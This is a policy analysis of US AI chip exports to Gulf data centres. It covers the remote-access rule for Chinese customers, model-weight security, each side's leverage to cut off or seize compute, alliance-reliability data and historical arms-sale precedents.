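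The limit is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule allows a single buyer each year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

The 12 million threshold may apply to each Chinese company separately or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Katten describes it as covering computing for a single restricted company, while Holland & Knight refers to "entities" in the plural. If it applies to each company, one campus could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without a licence. Even if it applies to all customers together, a single company could rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators, unless somebody compared their records.

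### How much of the Emirati gap the rule closes

Just Security warned that the July 2026 waiver for approved Emirati buyers removed the limits on Chinese remote access to data centres in the UAE, because BIS had imposed those limits through licences.

The November rule closes most of this gap for large Chinese customers, because it applies to G42 despite the waiver. The limit is about 300 GB200s, which is less than 1 per cent of the 35,000 chips BIS authorised for G42 in November 2025 and far too few to train a leading model quickly.

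Smaller rentals remain unrestricted under this provision, and BIS may approve larger ones. Enforcement depends on G42's own customer checks, which its suppliers must review but no independent auditor has to confirm. In February 2026, G42 announced a framework meant to show how customers use its computing power, as part of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald describe the framework as still under development.

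The rule also doesn't cover users with no connection to a restricted country. An Emirati, Indian or French company could rent the whole campus and train a frontier model there. A licence could have prohibited this or required American consent. The November rule is therefore a reasonable substitute for the lost conditions if the goal is to deny China computing power, but it doesn't restore functional control in Mowshowitz's sense.

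### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, which BIS put on the Entity List after a smuggling investigation, became the best-known case in the debate over remote access. A listing is an administrative decision, not a conviction, and requires reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities harm US security or foreign policy.

Other claims are much less certain. The Vanguard USA, relying on TechCrunch, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a scandal over an alleged Chinese spy with links to Megaspeed. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access to AI* reports that his departure increased concern about Chinese companies renting chips in South-East Asia. Neither report establishes that the person was a spy or that Megaspeed gave Chinese customers access to its chips.

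The difference between smuggling and renting could matter if the case reaches a court. Sending chips to China without a licence was clearly illegal throughout this period, but many lawyers thought the rules allowed renting them to a Chinese company. A case about rentals might therefore depend on BIS's claim about what the 2023 control means.

### The argument for letting Chinese companies rent

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also oppose a complete ban on renting chips to Chinese companies. The argument against a ban is that renting keeps these companies dependent on the cloud provider, which keeps the chips and can end the service. A Chinese company that cannot rent has more reason to buy from Huawei and adapt its software to Huawei's chips, which would give China's chip industry money and experience.

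Critics reply that some of the customers pose a security risk. The think tank FDD (2026), which wants clearer and stronger controls, sees clear evidence that companies embedded in China's military industry gained access to large amounts of computing power after the 2025 rollback.

The argument about dependence is strongest for companies that use rented chips to run a service, because the service stops when the cloud provider cuts them off. It is weak for training, because a customer that has downloaded a finished model no longer needs the provider for that model. A good policy would treat the two uses differently, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose, but operators can't always tell them apart. The November rule uses a quantity limit and an exemption for recommender systems as a rough substitute for that distinction. This seems sensible, although 750 H100s will become less useful to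 Chinese companies as models grow, and BIS may then have to decide whether to raise the limit.

### Why hosting a model abroad adds risk

A data centre that serves a model needs a copy of the model's weights. If OpenAI runs its best model in Abu Dhabi, the weights have to be there too, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without paying OpenAI or following its safety rules. Unlike stealing a chip, copying a model leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice.

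A model's files are small enough to move easily. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes about 13 minutes to transfer at 10 gigabits per second. If the operator limits outgoing traffic from the servers to one megabyte per second, the transfer takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff much more time to notice it. Such a limit can be practical on servers that only answer users, because the answers are mostly short text.

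Spies also target data centres in the United States, and a well-guarded one in Abu Dhabi could be safer than a poorly guarded one in Texas. But each new site creates another copy of the weights to protect, and at a foreign site the host government can put pressure on staff and enter the building. BIS recognised in its guidance on the Diffusion Rule that different companies may own a data centre, guard it, own its chips, run its computer security and use its computing power. A weakness at any of these companies could expose the weights, so a deal should specify what each one is responsible for.

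Confidential computing can help protect models by keeping their weights unreadable to local administrators, but it also makes it harder for an operator to see what a suspicious customer is doing. An exporter can reasonably want it on servers that run American models and be less keen on it for servers rented to unknown customers.

The risk depends on how the campus is used. A campus that only rents chips to local companies holds no American model weights, but one where an American developer trains its next model holds that model's weights and probably some of the company's research methods.

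### Security levels and who meets them

The best-known public scale for protecting model weights is in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
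| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies |

Levels 4 and 5 are the relevant ones for a frontier model in the Gulf, because foreign intelligence services are the most likely thieves. Level 5 is so demanding that Nevo and colleagues thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

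The United States briefly had security requirements of its own. The Diffusion Rule's programme for validated buyers required data centres to meet standards for physical security, computer security and staff screening (reproduced on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US regulations). Companies with approval to build in many countries also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. BIS has since abolished both the programme and the control on exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are not published). As far as that control is concerned, an American developer can now decide for itself whether to put its best model on a server in Abu Dhabi. Just Security had already warned in July that Washington would have less visibility and legal authority to protect weights in the Gulf.

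No known public assessment places Stargate UAE, Microsoft's sites in Abu Dhabi, or the planned sites in Norway and South Korea at any of RAND's levels. Large cloud companies publish security certificates for their data centres, such as those for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. An ISO 27001 certificate shows that an auditor has checked that the company manages its security risks in an organised way, but it doesn't show that the company could stop a state intelligence service. The undisclosed conditions in Microsoft's and G42's licences may have been stricter than the standard. A developer considering a foreign site can send its own experts to test the defences. Outsiders can't judge the result unless somebody publishes it, and operators are often reluctant to do so because a detailed report could help an attacker.

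## Who can cut off whom once the data centre is running?

Both sides can do serious damage, but at very different speeds. The host state can stop a data centre in minutes, because it controls the power supply and the police. The United States can act within hours only if an American company operates the site. Otherwise, its main threat is to refuse to supply the next generation of chips, but the existing ones would keep running for years.

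### What each side can do

The times below are rough estimates based on what each step involves.

| Side | Step | Time to take effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Order American companies to stop service | Hours to days | Affects only what American companies operate |
| United States | End software support and spare parts | Months or longer | The chips keep running on the software they have |
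| United States | Refuse new chips | Years | Existing chips keep working |
| Host state | Cut the power | Minutes | Also stops local services that use the site |
| Host state | Seize the site | Hours to take; days or weeks to get the chips working again | Ends the supply of new chips |
| Host state | Change the law on who may run or use the site | Weeks to months | American companies may leave |
| Host state | Withhold promised investment in the United States | Months | Money already spent stays there |

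Just Security suggests that the Gulf states might freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or even seize the chips if they thought Washington had broken its commitments, or if AI became so important that they wanted more control over it.

The United States can refuse to export new chips with little legal effort. The Commerce Department can block exports of advanced chips without asking Congress, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains. In G42's case, BIS would only have to let the company's approval lapse in April 2027.

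Ending support is a weaker threat than it sounds. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware (*US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*) that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. Yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have sold hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents in China, presumably because the chips work well enough without Nvidia's help. A large site would still go without security fixes and software for the newest models, so the damage would build up gradually.

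An order to American companies would work much faster. Microsoft's staff could close customers' accounts in Abu Dhabi and lock out local administrators within a day. But some of those customers would be American or from third countries, and the idle chips would still be in a building that Emirati police can enter.

### How much computing power survives a cut-off

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy call the threat to withhold future licences the government's strongest tool, because AI chips need replacing every three to five years. That is a reasonable estimate of how long a chip stays competitive, but chips probably keep working for longer. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year, which suggests a much longer life, though the sample is small and older chips may fail more often. The big American cloud companies have typically depreciated their servers over five or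 six years.

Operators retire working chips mainly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity. A buyer that can't get newer chips has no such reason to retire its old ones, especially in the Gulf, where cheap energy makes them less expensive to run. Withholding new chips would therefore take longer to hurt the buyer than the three-to-five-year figure suggests.

The table shows what share of a site's chips would remain in service after the US government stopped all deliveries. A "mature" site has bought the same number of chips every year and has just received its latest batch. A "new" site received all its chips in the past few weeks.

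| Site and working life of chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature site, three years | 67% | 33% | None |
| Mature site, five years | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| New site, three years | 100% | 100% | None |
| New site, five years | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either site, if the operator retires only broken chips | Over 99% | 99% | 98% |

If the exporter stops supplying chips, a mature site still has a share 1 − *t*/*L* of its computing power after *t* years, where *L* is the working life of a chip. The threat to stop supply is weakest just after a large delivery, when the host has years of computing power left, and grows stronger as the chips age and the next order approaches.

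The same arithmetic shows what a host state could gain from a seizure. The reported Emirati plan is for 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. With a five-year working life, the full campus would hold 2.5 million chips, 500,000 of them G42's. If the state seized them all and Washington stopped deliveries, the state would at first have five times G42's share. As chips wore out, that would fall to three times G42's share after two years and equal it after four.

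However, G42's own chips would have been newer by then. If a new generation arrives every two years and is 2.5 times as powerful as the last, roughly the step from the H100 to the GB200, the seized chips would provide less computing power than G42's lawful share by the end of the third year. The state would have given up all later generations for two or three years of extra computing power.

Taking control of the existing chips but losing access to new ones is a poor trade for a government that expects AI to spread over decades, but it could look attractive to one that expects AI to decide the balance of power within three years. The choice also depends on how the host state plans to use the chips. A lack of new chips would quickly hurt a developer competing at the frontier, while an intelligence agency or a nuclear weapons laboratory could still do a great deal with old ones.

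### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Economists have studied a similar problem in mining and oil. Raymond Vernon introduced the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how it works. Before a mining company invests, it can choose between countries, so a government has to offer it good terms. Once it has dug the mine, it can't take the mine away. The government can then raise taxes, demand a larger share or seize the business. Local companies also learn the trade, so the government needs the foreign company less. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) uses a question from Vernon's last book, "What have you done for me lately?", to sum up the host government's attitude after the company has invested.

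An American cloud company that builds in Abu Dhabi is in much the same position as the mining company, because the host could seize its building, cables and chips. But a data centre, unlike copper ore in the ground, loses value without new chips. Eden and colleagues find that companies in high-technology manufacturing often kept their bargaining power after they had invested, because they could keep the host dependent on a stream of new technology. Seizures were also rarer than the theory might suggest. Even between 1960 and 1976, when they were most common, governments in developing countries took fewer than 5 per cent of foreign-owned firms.

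The exporter can also gain bargaining power after the deal, at least until another supplier can offer comparable chips. When G42 buys chips itself, Nvidia has already been paid, and G42 has put its own money into buildings and power supplies that lose much of their value unless the US government keeps approving new chips.

Eden and colleagues describe several cases that show what protected investors:

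- Chile nationalised the mines of two American copper companies in the early 1970s. Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad, and received nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no allies in Chile and received nothing.
- In Canada, foreign oil companies defeated a national energy programme by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs out of the country and cancelling new investment.
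- In Mexico, the government had most power over foreign carmakers when they were trying to enter its market. The carmakers grew stronger later, as local suppliers and dealers came to depend on them.

Cloud companies could copy parts of all three. A seizure would hurt the host more if local banks, lenders from several countries and foreign customers also stood to lose from it, as Kennecott's allies did. A cloud company can cancel the next shipment of chips, but it can remove installed chips only with the host's permission. As in Mexico, its bargaining position may improve as more of the local economy uses its services. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, told EnterpriseAM that there was already "a genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies.

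### Does Gulf investment in America work as a hostage?

The promised Emirati investment in American data centres could make both sides more likely to keep the deal. It could serve as what economists call a hostage, something valuable that one party puts within the other's reach and stands to lose if it breaks a promise. Williamson (1983) observes in *Credible Commitments* that credible promises and credible threats both tend to depend on irreversible, specialised investments. He distinguishes promises, which involve reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which are one side's attempt to gain an advantage.

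Three kinds of asset are involved in the Emirati deal, and they work in different directions:

- **Emirati assets already in the United States** support the UAE's promises. Washington could freeze Core42's data centres in New York and Minneapolis, or MGX's shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.
- **American-owned chips in Abu Dhabi** support the American promise to keep supplying chips, because the UAE could seize them if Washington broke its word.
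- **Emirati money that nobody has yet paid** is no hostage at all. It gives the UAE leverage, because it can withhold the money.

The UAE's data centres in the United States are small compared with the campus in Abu Dhabi. Core42's two American sites will draw less than half as much power as the first phase of Stargate UAE. The UAE's shareholdings in American companies may be worth more, but outsiders don't know their value. Anthropic's stock market filing shows that no Gulf investor owns as much as 5 per cent of the company, according to EnterpriseAM. At the valuation of $1.5–1.75 trillion that existing investors expect, each Gulf investor's stake is therefore worth less than about $88 billion. If the UAE really built as much computing power in the United States as at home, the two sides would have similar amounts at risk in each other's territory.

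A hostage works best if it is worth a lot to the side that gives it and little to the side that holds it, because otherwise the holder is tempted to keep it. American chips in Abu Dhabi are a poor hostage because they are exactly what the UAE wants. An Emirati data centre in New York poses the same problem for the UAE, because Americans could keep using it after a seizure. Shares that the US government could freeze are a better hostage, because freezing them hurts the owner without giving the government anything it can use.

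A threat to freeze or seize the other side's assets must also be believable. Washington would hesitate to freeze Emirati investments if doing so scared off other foreign investors whose money American AI companies need. The chips in Abu Dhabi belong to companies such as Microsoft, but the US government made the promise to keep supplying the UAE, so a president who wanted to break that promise might accept Microsoft's loss. Gulf investment in America gives the UAE a reason to keep its side of the deal, but so far it is too small to secure a 5-gigawatt campus.

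### Why buyers fear dependence

The Gulf states have already been cut off once, when the licence requirement of late 2023 stopped nearly all sales of Nvidia's best chips to them. Cinzia Bianco and Herman Quarles van Ufford of the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, write in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trump's AI thaw* that, as a result, flagship projects stalled and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

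A buyer can also lose access because of someone else's offence. After the Super Micro charges in March 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to consider suspending all active licences for exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China and to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. Soliman did not expect a complete reversal in the Gulf even if the Democrats won the House, which they have since done.

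American ownership adds to the worry. In a passage quoted by Eden, Vernon asked in 1981 how states would deal with companies that are "conduits through which other sovereigns exert their influence". A ministry in Riyadh or Paris that uses an American cloud service depends on a company that must obey orders from Washington. Some Europeans therefore want "sovereign compute", meaning data centres under European law and control. Just Security warned in 2025 that Europe should not assume it would always have unrestricted access to American AI chips.

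Bianco and Quarles van Ufford want Europe and the Gulf to protect each other from American and Chinese pressure. They point to Colosseum, a computing centre in Italy that G42 is developing with the Italian company iGenius, and to an agreement between France and the UAE for a 1.4-gigawatt campus. Gulf investors spread their risk, and Europe gets money for computing centres that it governs.

These projects offer only partial independence. European control of Colosseum protects its users from an order to an American cloud company, but it runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the American government could still refuse to approve sales of the next generation. Buying from AMD or Qualcomm wouldn't help, because their chips need the same approvals. Open AI models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the separate risk that an American developer withdraws a model, because customers can keep running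 their own copies.

### Built-in shut-off mechanisms

A remote switch inside each chip would let the exporter stop a data centre in seconds, whoever operated it. Nvidia strongly opposes such switches. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. Nvidia responded publicly in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denying that its chips have kill switches and arguing that they never should.

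Nvidia's main argument against built-in shut-off switches is that hackers could find and use them, and the same chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and scientific computers. It cites the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also expects shut-off switches to damage trust in American technology, and compares them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It does not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature that lets owners wipe a lost phone.

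Nvidia has a commercial interest here, since many customers would avoid a chip that a foreign government could disable. Its security argument is still good, but it applies best to hidden switches. The two governments could agree openly on a different mechanism, such as a chip that needs a signed permit every few months. The buyer would know the terms in advance, and the governments would have some time for talks in a dispute. The hacking risk would remain, because anyone who stole the signing key or blocked the permits could disrupt many data centres at once.

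Nvidia has moved further on monitoring, deciding to require foreign rental companies to run tracking software that had been optional. The Standard calls the company's new openness to export limits a notable shift, but describes a system that tracks chips and mentions no way to disable them. The Chip Security Act, as the House committee passed it, would not require a shut-off either. It would have the Commerce Department study further safeguards against misuse and theft, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, so a shut-off requirement may be considered again.

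### Why more control can weaken a deal

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say Washington should refuse any deal that doesn't let it curtail the partner's access after a violation. They admit that foreign governments want to avoid exactly this. Stronger control protects the exporter if the deal goes wrong, but makes the deal worth less to the buyer.

If a buyer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that Washington will switch off the buyer's chips, the chance of five years without a shutdown is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A government that plans to run its hospitals and tax offices on those chips will want a lower price or a second supplier. If Washington can only refuse to supply new chips, the buyer can keep using the ones it has and gets several years to adjust after a dispute.

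The 2023 export controls gave Chinese companies an opening, but they also made American approval more valuable. G42 gave up sensitive Chinese holdings to ease American concerns, and secured a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. This kind of pressure works while the buyer has no equally good alternative. It also gives the buyer a reason to look for one, so if an exporter uses it often, it will probably work less well each time.

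Staged deliveries could protect the exporter without an off switch. *I'll Pay You Later* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez, 2023) offers some evidence from the oil industry. After 1967, the major powers intervened militarily less often, which made contracts abroad harder to enforce and expropriation more likely. Companies and host governments responded by delaying investment, production and taxation. The delay peaked at five years just after 1967 and disappeared as relationships matured. Each side had less to lose at the start, and the prospect of larger gains later gave both a reason to keep to the agreement.

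For chips, this means starting with small batches and increasing them as the partner builds a good record. The Emirati deal began this way, with a licence for up to 35,000 chips for G42. The July 2026 rule then removed the ceiling and kept only the April 2027 expiry date. A very large delivery before that date would weaken the threat not to renew the approval.

### Choosing the operator

Who can cut off service quickly depends on who operates the data centre. If American companies run most of a campus and a local company runs the rest, each side has some protection, because Washington can stop service on the American part within hours and the host can keep its essential public services on the local part. The reported 80/20 split in the UAE could work this way if the American companies own and operate their share.

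Just Security was more worried about an arrangement in which G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies only had the right to rent most of it. The UAE could then more easily combine all the chips for a single national project. Splitting the campus into separate sites would make this harder, and American companies may want the split anyway to protect themselves from commercial espionage.

### Data embassies

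A data embassy is a group of servers located in one state but governed by the law of another. In the best-known example, Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval, according to EnterpriseAM. No Gulf state has one yet.

Commentators have proposed that US jurisdiction should cover data on American-run servers in the Gulf, which would reassure American customers. The UAE could also keep copies of its government data in another country, under Emirati law. An attack or a cut-off at home would then do less damage, and the UAE would be less afraid of depending on foreign companies.

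Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, told EnterpriseAM that hosting sensitive work it can't see is a lot to ask of any country. Hosting backup copies of Estonia's databases is a small request compared with hosting hundreds of megawatts of AI chips. A host that gave up jurisdiction over most of a 5-gigawatt campus would have little say over what might become its largest computing facility. The host would still control the electricity, so a data embassy protects data from the host's courts and inspectors much better than it protects the service from interruption.

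## How long can the partner and the site be relied on?

A host state can meet every security term in 2027 and no longer be a reliable partner by 2032. Mowshowitz's second condition covers only that risk, but a deal can also end early if the exporter changes its policy or an enemy destroys the data centre. If the partner changes sides, a rival may gain the use of the chips. If the exporter changes its policy, the partner keeps chips that slowly go out of date and has less reason to honour its own promises. If an enemy destroys the site, the computing power is lost, but no rival gains it.

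The 2026 war with Iran made the UAE look like a more reliable partner and a less reliable place to build.

### How often states honour their alliances

Political scientists usually measure reliability by what states did when a war activated their treaties. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Leeds, Long and Mitchell found that allies did what they had promised 74.5 per cent of the time in the period up to 1944. Two studies from around 1980 had found that allies joined the fighting only about a quarter of the time, but Leeds, Long and Mitchell objected that many treaties apply only to a named enemy or region, and that some don't require anyone to fight.

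Brett Ashley Leeds, a political scientist at Rice University, then examined why states broke their alliance commitments. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that they often did so after their power or their way of making policy had changed. Non-democracies and major powers were also more likely to break commitments. In the Gulf deals, the host is a non-democracy and the exporter is a major power.

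Later estimates are lower. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the data to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) and found that states fulfilled 50 per cent of their alliance commitments, or 41 per cent for defence pacts alone. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, which uses newer data, puts the rate at about two-thirds over two centuries. It also finds lower reliability after 1945, though a few closely related cases account for much of the drop among multilateral alliances.

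In some datasets on alliance reliability, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) attributes this to how researchers count. They include only alliances that a war between states has tested, so an alliance that deters every attack never enters the sample. They also count help only if the ally joins the war, which leaves out cases such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when American forces supported Taiwan without fighting China. Nieman and Gibler argue that democracies may look reliable only because they tend to be in peaceful places, where nobody calls on them to honour their commitments.

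How long alliances last is probably a better measure for a compute deal than how allies behave in wartime, because Washington needs the host to stay aligned in ordinary years. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) traces 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. In 105 cases, one side broke the terms or walked out. Another 75 alliances ended in renegotiation, 47 ran their course, and 33 ended because a member lost its independence. The rest were still in force at the end of the study or had been replaced by new agreements with the same obligations.

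Several changes made an early end more likely, whether by violation or by renegotiation:

- A change of more than 10 per cent in either member's power raised the yearly risk by 88 per cent.
- A change in either member's political institutions raised it by 53 per cent.
- A fall in the outside threat raised it by 62 per cent, though this result depends on where one sets the threshold for a "fall".
- A new alliance with an outside state raised it by 226 per cent. Leeds and Savun think this figure is misleadingly high, because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one.

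Violations were 62 per cent less likely when the agreement also covered non-military cooperation, and 59 per cent less likely when it was between a major and a minor power. Ratified treaties were no less likely to be violated than less formal agreements. Alliances with more peacetime military coordination were more likely to be violated, and Leeds and Savun have no clear explanation for this.

These figures apply imperfectly to the Gulf, because neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia has a treaty that obliges the United States to defend it. Political scientists call such a relationship an alignment. Its obligations are vaguer, so a state that drifts away breaks no explicit promise and probably damages its reputation less. This is a reason to expect more ruptures than the alliance data suggest. But a compute deal requires much less than going to war, and the Gulf relationships have the two features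 that reduced violations most, unequal power and cooperation on many subjects.

Norway and South Korea fit the data better. Norway has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1949, and South Korea since 1953. American alliances have lasted more than 40 years on average, according to Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy.

### From a yearly risk to the life of a chip

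Leeds and Savun's sample contains 3,878 alliance-years, in which one year of one alliance counts as one. Dividing the 105 violations by that number gives a risk of about 2.7 per cent a year. If the yearly risk *p* stays constant, the chance of at least one rupture in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ.

| Yearly risk | Over 5 years, a chip's competitive life | Over 20 years, a building's life |
|---|---|---|
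| 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 2.7% (the historical rate) | 13% | 42% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |
| 10% | 41% | 88% |

The historical rate includes violations by either side, because Leeds and Savun could not reliably tell who was to blame. It therefore covers a reversal in Washington as well as one in Abu Dhabi. The risk also changes over time, rising around wars, successions and elections.

The chips also lose value over time, so less is lost if a rupture comes later. If they lose a fifth of their original value each year, a 2.7 per cent yearly risk gives an expected loss of about 6.5 per cent of that value, half the 13 per cent chance of a rupture. The exporter can also reconsider before each new delivery, but whoever paid for the building cannot, and carries the 20-year risk.

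Modest annual risks add up over several years. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the partner changes sides, a 5 per cent chance that the exporter reverses its policy, and a 1 per cent chance that an attack destroys the site. The chance of five years without any of these events is (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99)⁵, or about 67 per cent. This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, but the war has shown that they are not.

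### The F-14s sold to Iran

Under Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, Iran was one of the closest American partners in the Middle East. In 1974 it ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, then the US Navy's most advanced fighter, with long-range Phoenix missiles. As with the Gulf deals, the buyer's capital was part of the attraction. The manufacturer, Grumman, was short of money, and an Iranian state bank lent it $75 million.

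Iran received 79 of the aircraft between 1976 and 1978. In August 1978 the CIA judged that the country was not even in a pre-revolutionary situation. The Shah fled five months later, and the revolutionary government inherited the whole fleet. Washington cut off military supplies after militants seized its embassy in Tehran in November 1979.

Iran kept flying its F-14s after the 1979 revolution and used them throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. It stripped some for parts, bought other parts on the black market and learned to make a few itself. In 1985 it flew 25 of them over Tehran at once. After the US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, the Pentagon had many of them shredded to keep parts from reaching Iran.

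The comparison with chips holds in two respects. A friendly government can fall soon after the last delivery, with little warning, and advanced equipment can keep working after relations break down and the maker stops supporting it. But an F-14 delivered in 1976 was still dangerous in 1988, while a twelve-year-old AI chip would be of little use for training a frontier model. Aircraft also need far more spare parts than chips do.

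In other ways chips are the riskier export. Iran could not give Moscow remote use of its F-14s, but a host that turned hostile could give Chinese users remote access to a data centre the same day. Ownership also affects the risk. Iran's air force owned the F-14s, while most of the planned Emirati campus is for American companies, whose staff could at least lock the accounts before leaving.

### The F-35s the UAE did not get

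In November 2020, shortly after the UAE established relations with Israel, the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to sell the UAE 50 F-35 stealth fighters, along with drones and munitions, for about $23 billion. The Senate narrowly declined to block the sale. The UAE signed the agreement on 20 January 2021, the day Joe Biden became president.

The new administration reviewed the sale and agreed to proceed on conditions. It wanted the UAE to remove Huawei's equipment from its mobile networks, because American officials feared the equipment could gather information about the aircraft. It also wanted limits on how the UAE could use the jets. Reports that China was building a military facility at a port near Abu Dhabi had already strained relations. In December 2021 the UAE suspended the talks, citing technical requirements, restrictions on its sovereign control of the aircraft,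 and cost. That month it ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France.

The episode shows how much the UAE can dislike American control over something it has paid for, and how a change of president can alter the terms of a signed agreement. But the UAE had a good substitute in the Rafale, and it has none as good for Nvidia's best chips. Removing Huawei from a national phone network is also a bigger job than removing it from one company's data centres. These differences may explain why G42 accepted a similar demand two years later.

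By law, the administration has to notify Congress of a large arms sale, and Congress can vote to stop it. BIS approved G42 for unlimited chips without any such step, so the approval was quicker to get and is easier to withdraw.

### Gulf ties with China

G42 used to work with Huawei and owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware, and by early 2024 it had given up its Chinese investments. They reportedly went to Lunate, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees.

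For data security, it was more important to remove Chinese equipment from the data centres than to divest the ByteDance shares, because only the equipment could leak data. The divestment is also weak evidence of a lasting change of loyalty, because the same person kept control of the investments.

The rest of the country did not follow G42 in pulling back from China. The state telecoms company e& still works with Huawei. June Park told EnterpriseAM that two of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, ADIA and Mubadala, continue to invest in China. The UAE has also bought Chinese drones and training jets, and its air force has held exercises with China's in Xinjiang since 2023.

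Saudi Arabia's links with China are at least as old. It bought Chinese ballistic missiles in the 1980s, and the two countries' navies have trained together. Huawei Cloud has operated in the kingdom since September 2023, and Saudi state funds have invested in Chinese AI companies, including some under American sanctions.

Hedging between the United States and China is a likelier danger than either state joining a Chinese bloc. Both states still depend on the United States for most of their advanced weapons. *If Compute is the New Oil*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published shortly before the war, describes states that continue to hedge between the two powers even as they signal alignment with one. Alliance research is poor at measuring this. If a host quietly let a few Chinese customers exceed their limits, it would break no alliance, so the data would not show it.

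### The UAE in the war with Iran

The UAE first lobbied Washington not to attack Iran, but changed course after Iran's retaliation fell heavily on Emirati territory. It carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran in coordination with the United States and Israel, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. An American official said the decision to fight had shown the White House that the UAE was a reliable ally.

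The decision required sacrifice, which is better evidence of commitment than speeches. But the UAE was fighting Iran while Iran was bombing it. Its conduct shows that it will stand with the United States against Iran, and is much weaker evidence of what it would do in a dispute between the United States and China, the UAE's largest source of imports. If the war leaves Iran much weaker, the shared threat will shrink, which is one of the changes that Leeds and Savun associate with alliances ending early.

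Emirati officials also saw that their support gave them bargaining power. After the war began, they went directly to the White House to ask for better export status, citing India, which received easier access to American technology after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. But India is an awkward precedent, because it later bought Russian S-400 air defence systems despite its close defence ties with Washington.

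A loyal partner may still be unable to keep a data centre secure. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help against Iran did not show that it could protect a data centre.

On balance, the war is good evidence that the UAE will remain a military partner for the next few years, which is most of the time a chip stays competitive. It is weak evidence about the 2030s and almost no evidence about Chinese customers. There is no comparable published account of a Saudi military contribution.

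### Changes of policy in Washington

The exporter, the United States, has so far been the less predictable party. It changed its terms for the UAE several times between October 2023 and July 2026, and even approved chips arrived late. BIS authorised G42's purchase in November 2025. At an event in May 2026, Georgia Adamson of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said that none of the chips had been delivered (Bhakta, 2026, *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race*). Mohammed Soliman, speaking at the same event, called uncertainty in American policy the bigger problem. By July only a first batch had reached G42, according to Just Security.

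Democrats won the House of Representatives in November 2026, which has added to the uncertainty. They take control in January 2027, three months before G42's approval expires. They can then hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to BIS's budget, but they cannot reverse the July rule alone, because a new law needs the Senate and either the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

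An investigation could still make BIS more reluctant to renew the approval. At a hearing in July, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement smelled like "an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or executives of World Liberty Financial. Whatever an inquiry finds, a later president would find it easier to reverse a policy that the public associates with a predecessor's family business.

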